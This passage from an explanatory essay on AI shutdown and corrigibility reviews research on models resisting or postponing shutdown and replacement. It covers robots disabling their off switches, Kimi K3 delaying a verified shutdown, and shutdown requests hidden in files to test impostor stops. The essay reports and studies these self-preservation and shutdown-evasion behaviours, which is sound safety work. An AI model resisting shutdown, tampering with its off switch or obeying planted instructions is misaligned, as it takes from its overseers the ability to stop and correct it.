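Training could also have given models a preference for staying in use that does not depend on any particular task. The role-swap test is the strongest evidence for this, because many models defended the old system only when they were playing it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That fits the change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which described obsolescence as unsettling only after its assistant training.

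Developers may unintentionally encourage such a preference. Kahn points out that the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour mentions the company's plan to preserve the weights, or adjustable numbers, of retired models. Claude could conclude from this that deleting a model is a serious matter, even though the document does not tell it to protect itself or other models.

Several results count against a strong preference for self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro rarely protected itself when it was alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would let a worse system replace it. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference could still exist, but thinks the maths test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

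"Survival drive" is therefore a poor name for the behavior seen in these tests. Most of the interference depends on another reason, such as an unfinished task or a colleague to protect, whereas a survival drive wouldn't need one. Davaripour makes a similar point about his own experiment, in which a small model chose between letting a process run and stopping it. He calls some of its choices shutdown avoidance but does not infer that the model had any motive or desire.

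A model that resisted shutdown when it had finished its work, had clear orders to stop and had nobody else to protect would be better evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's last version of the maths test came close to these conditions, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time.

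## Can an AI be designed to accept being switched off?

Most of the models in these tests stopped when clearly ordered to, but a designer would like something more reliable than carefully worded orders. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called a machine that people can correct "corrigible". Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists their four conditions for such a machine. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It should also preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

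The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a shorter list of requirements. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because a machine could avoid interfering with its button by doing nothing.

### A reward for being off

The coffee robot locked a cover over its switch because being off was worth nothing to it. The simplest remedy is to make being off worth something, say u. With a 0.9 chance of delivery, a 0.3 chance of a shutdown and a cost of 0.05 for locking the cover, as before, the robot's options are now worth:

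leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × u = 0.63 + 0.3u

lock the cover: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

The robot leaves the switch alone when 0.3 × (0.9 − u) is at most 0.05, that is, when u is at least about 0.73. But if u is above 0.9, the robot prefers being off to fetching coffee, so it has a reason to press the switch itself.

Any value of u between 0.73 and 0.9 works, but the range depends on the robot's circumstances. If the corridor is clear and the chance of delivery rises to 0.99, u has to be at least 0.82. If the coffee machine then breaks and the chance falls to 0.5, a robot with a u of 0.82 will switch itself off instead of looking for another machine. The range also shrinks as tampering gets easier. If locking the cover takes no effort, only a u of exactly 0.9 gives the robot no reason either to lock it or to switch itself off.

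A designer can deal with this by having the robot recalculate u so that it always equals the value the robot expects from carrying on, a method called utility indifference. Being off is then worth 0.9 when the chance of delivery is 0.9, and 0.5 when the chance is 0.5. When u is 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 and locking the cover is worth 0.85, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It also gains nothing by pressing the switch.

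Indifference does much less to meet Soares and colleagues' other conditions. If the wire to the switch comes loose, the robot has no reason to give up even 0.01 to repair it, because it expects 0.9 whether or not the switch works. If it builds a second robot to help with the coffee, it has no reason to give that one a switch.

An indifferent robot also plans as though nobody will ever stop it. Suppose fitting a lid to the cup would lower the chance of delivery by 0.02, and the lid's only purpose is to prevent a scalding spill if someone switches the robot off on the stairs. The robot gets full compensation for a shutdown whether or not anyone is scalded, so it leaves the lid off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises what Soares and colleagues found: at best, a designer can make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching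 itself off.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed AI systems whose final goal is to be shut down. People could get useful work from such a system by controlling its switch and promising to press it once a task is done. A robot promised shutdown in return for coffee, for example, would fetch the coffee, and it would not resist anyone who wanted to switch it off early. A robot clever enough to reach its own switch would press it, so this kind of machine would tend to stop just as it became hard to control.

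The weakness is that the robot may find a quicker way to make people press the switch. If people switch off robots that throw cups, the robot has a reason to throw cups. It might also try to stop anyone from ever switching it on again. Thornley's ban on causing the button to be pressed rules this design out. Thorstad drops the ban because he does not assume that it is bad for a machine to encourage a shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A robot that reports a fault in its own brakes helps people, but a designer would still need to stop it from creating the fault.

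All these robots plan ahead, whereas the foundry robot could come to avoid technicians without planning, because its critic associated them with trouble. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this kind of learning in 2016. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that certain learning methods can still find the behavior that would earn the most reward without interruptions, as long as the interruptions stay within certain limits. That would help with the foundry robot's habit, but not with the coffee robot, which can work out what it would lose in a shutdown without having experienced one.

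### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed what the robot believes about its goal. In their off-switch game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is not sure what that is. It can act without her approval, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old tree. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its owner would like the extra light, which would make cutting worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she loves the tree, which would make it worth −10. Its options are worth:

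cut the tree down at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

tell her and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits because its owner knows whether she loves the tree. If she switches it off, she prevents a mistake that would have gone against its own goal. This robot treats her pressing the switch as evidence about what she wants, whereas an indifferent robot treats it like a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

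The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and human error can remove it. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether that means keeping a tree she dislikes or losing one she loves:

| Robot's confidence that she wants the tree gone | Value of cutting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
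| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers to its owner only while it thinks the owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong. That is reasonable if the robot has good judgement. But people most need an off switch when a machine is confidently wrong, and a robot that is confidently wrong will not defer.

Sometimes a machine should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off button. For adults, they assume that mistakes are more common when little is at stake:

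chance that she lets the robot go ahead = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

U is what the action is worth to her, and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she approves an action worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time, but an action worth 1 only about 55 per cent of the time. The robot therefore gets less reliable guidance about small matters than about large ones.

A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot unsure of everything. A gardening robot that asked about every weed would be easy to switch off, but it would save its owner little work. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less valuable, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes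 a fine balance between making a robot too certain to defer to irrational people and making it too inefficient to be useful.

In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. The gardening robot, for example, could lock the cover over its switch and read its owner's diary to learn what she wants. Even without the diary, a robot that works for her for years will become more certain of what she wants and so have less reason to wait for her decision.

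Thorstad thinks an ordinary request can partly serve the same purpose. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. A machine might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. The request is also a warning that something may be badly wrong, which should make the machine less confident that it should carry on.

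That is a plausible account of a machine that cares what people want. The off-switch game also assumes a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person. Russell's coffee robot, however, cares only about coffee, so all it would learn from a request is that someone was about to interrupt the delivery.

### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley proved in 2024 that a large class of agents will interfere with their off switches. The agents in his theorem have preferences that meet certain standards of consistency, and they plan by predicting their own later choices. They care about the results of tampering with the switch but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after being shut down, and will try to cause one if it has the opposite preference.

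Thornley's solution is an agent with no preference either way, which differs from indifference. If the woman choosing between swimming and visiting a lonely friend were exactly indifferent, a free coffee at the pool would persuade her to swim. It probably wouldn't, because she has no common measure for health and friendship. Philosophers call preferences like hers incomplete. Just as the coffee would sway an indifferent person, a small improvement in what an indifferent robot expects from running gives it a reason to protect itself unless something recalculates u. A robot with incomplete preferences would have no such reason.

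Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Among runs that last ten minutes, the coffee robot would prefer one that ends with a delivery, and among runs that last one minute, one in which it gets as far as possible. It would never prefer a ten-minute run to a one-minute run. Locking the cover would make a long run more likely, but the robot has no preference for long runs. Locking it would also waste time and energy in a run of any length, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

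Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) have trained small agents to behave like this. Thorstad describes the tests, which take place in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. It has a limited number of moves, but it can get more by stepping on a button that delays the end of the game. The training reward is lower when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length, so the agent learns to vary them. The researchers measure this with a score called neutrality:

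neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game nine times in ten scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the longer game scores 0. A second score, usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

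Thorstad objects that this way of measuring usefulness ignores how many coins an agent forgoes by not always choosing the longer game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he does not pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

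A defender can reply that the agent loses coins only when it controls how long it runs, and designers want people to control that instead. If people do, a neutral agent can collect as many coins as any other. But useful machines also have to do routine things to keep themselves running. A robot vacuum cleaner with no preference about how long it ran would have no reason to return to its charger. Its designers would need to make it neutral about being shut down by people but still have it avoid a flat battery, a finer distinction than these gridworlds test.

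A designer could also avoid the result of Thornley's theorem by making an agent care about whether it has tampered with the button. For the coffee robot, this means raising the penalty for locking the cover from 0.05 to more than 0.27. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train this aversion into an agent. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would already be reluctant to tamper after they had asked it to stop. The coffee robot shows why Thornley might be worried, since a more valuable delivery would require a larger penalty, and the robot could still look for a form of tampering that its designers had not thought to penalise.

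### A machine that does not care whether it exists

Mao argues that making a machine defer to people treats the symptom, and that designers should remove the value it places on its own existence. The proposal is called existential indifference, and its formal condition is:

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

Here s and s′ are two situations that are identical except that the system is running in one and off in the other. U is how much the system values a situation, and G is how well the situation serves the system's goal. The formula means that the system values its own existence only for what it contributes to the goal.

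The original coffee robot already meets this condition, and it still locks the cover. Mao accepts that such a system may resist an unjustified shutdown because it can better achieve its goal by staying on. The proposal therefore needs further measures, such as barring the system from planning around its own existence. Mao acknowledges that a capable system might get around this restriction by protecting "task continuity" instead, and calls this an open problem.

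Mao would also reward a system for helping its replacement. Suppose that if someone switches the coffee robot off, a second robot will take over and deliver the coffee with a probability of 0.85. If the first robot's goal is for the coffee to arrive, whichever robot brings it, being off is worth 0.85. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.885, more than the 0.85 it would get by locking the cover.

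However, this depends on the second robot having the same goal. If the owner now wants tea, and the replacement will bring tea, being off is again worth nothing to the first robot, so it locks the cover. A machine that cares about its goal has the strongest reason to resist replacement when that goal is wrong, which is also when people have the strongest reason to replace it. An additional reward for accepting replacement could outweigh this, but the designers would then have to choose a value for u again.

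Mao's experiments measure how models write, not whether they accept a shutdown. Further training on 500 artificial examples changed a model's wording in the intended direction on all five measures. But wording is a poor guide to behaviour. Mao scored 100 texts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and found no language that protected the model's self or its goals, yet Haiku sometimes resisted its own replacement in Migliarini and colleagues' role-swap test. Mao warns that a system could learn to sound calm about its own end while still preferring to continue.

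### Who is asking?

Developers use training, instructions and the surrounding software to influence how a language model responds to a shutdown. They do not set a value for u inside the model. If a model stops whenever it reads the word "stop", anyone who can get text into its input can halt it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also worked on, gave models a way to check who was asking them to shut down. The researchers took recordings of AI systems partway through programming and other computer tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first have the software check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

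With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that use a computer's command line, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers at work. The researchers also ran tests without the check. In some of those, they hid an unauthorised request in a file or a query result that the model read during its task, where the right response was to carry on:

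| Model | Failed to comply on Terminal-Bench, with check | Without check | Stopped for a hidden request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

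Without the check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. The most encouraging results came from Fable 5, which ignored nearly all the hidden requests and, when it could verify a genuine one, always complied on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested ten points in each recording with the check but only one without it. The models also had no way to verify the hidden requests, so these figures do not measure how well the check would protect a model from impostors.

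Some models carried on even after verification had removed doubt about whether the shutdown request was genuine. In the recordings of real developers, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the software had confirmed the request. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In another message, the model was told that it had used 95 per cent of its text allowance and must stop immediately, but Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. The more innocent failures included the 18.5 per cent on the developer recordings in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

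### Changing the model itself

Researchers can also try to change a model's response by altering its internal activity, a method called activation steering. Davaripour used it on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had to choose between stopping a process and keeping it running. A detector first checked whether a question was about shutdown. If it was, and the model chose to keep the process running, the method shifted the model's internal activity towards stopping. It tried up to five strengths and used the weakest one that changed the answer. If none did, it applied no steering.

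In the final test, the method left all 192 answers to ordinary questions unchanged, but it corrected only two of the 84 answers that it had a chance to correct. This raised the number of answers in favour of stopping from 76 to 78 out of 192. In both cases, the model already chose to stop when the two options appeared in the opposite order, so it was probably close to undecided before the steering. Sofroniew and colleagues eliminated blackmail in their scenario by steering Claude away from desperation, so a weak result in one small model does not rule out steering in general.

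Training changes a model more permanently, but it can't cover every situation in which someone might need to switch the model off. In a 2023 paper on this problem, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, most of those goals favour a different option. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible for today's models. By analogy, a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before.

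Thorstad is right that models apply what they have learned to new cases, but they do so unevenly. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent of the time on Terminal-Bench. A developer who tested it only on the first set would have greatly underestimated how often it could fail to comply elsewhere.

Training can also unintentionally change how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that small sets of ordinary-looking training examples can make small models more likely to express resistance to shutdown. Experts found such effects hard to predict. Machine learning researchers who read some of the datasets and guessed what each would do to a model were right 63 per cent of the time, compared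 with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. They measured only single answers, so the models could not interfere with a real shutdown. They also suspect that the extra training made models more likely to discuss shutdown instead of giving standard disclaimers. Even so, a developer who teaches a model to accept shutdown would be wise to test it again after any later training, even on unrelated subjects.

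### What acceptance costs

Removing a survival drive from a machine need not make it less useful. The coffee robot never had one, and it still protects itself well enough to deliver coffee. Weakening its instrumental reasons to keep running would make it less useful, because those reasons also lead it to charge its battery and avoid falling down the stairs. Ideally, a designer would remove only the reasons that apply when a person wants to stop the robot. The off-switch game comes closest to this, since its robot still values finishing the job but treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it should not.

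Designers could also build systems without lasting goals. Mao suggests rewarding a system only within separate episodes, so that it gains nothing by making sure it survives into the next one. LeCun similarly argued that the coffee robot has no reason to survive once the coffee arrives. Many language models already work roughly this way, since they have nothing further to pursue after answering a question or finishing a task.

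But a short-lived goal can still cause trouble while it lasts. The coffee robot locks its cover before the delivery. In Biyani and colleagues' main set of programming tasks, the failure rate was 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings and 1.2 per cent near the end, and models claimed more often towards the end that they had nearly finished. If an episode lasts for months, an interruption at any point in those months would set the system back.

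Developers could divide a long project into short episodes and have the system save its work after each one, so that it would never lose much in a shutdown. But they would lose some of the benefit of a machine that plans ahead. A construction robot on Mars whose goal covered only today's work would have no reason to sharpen the drill bit it needs tomorrow, unless someone included sharpening in today's work.
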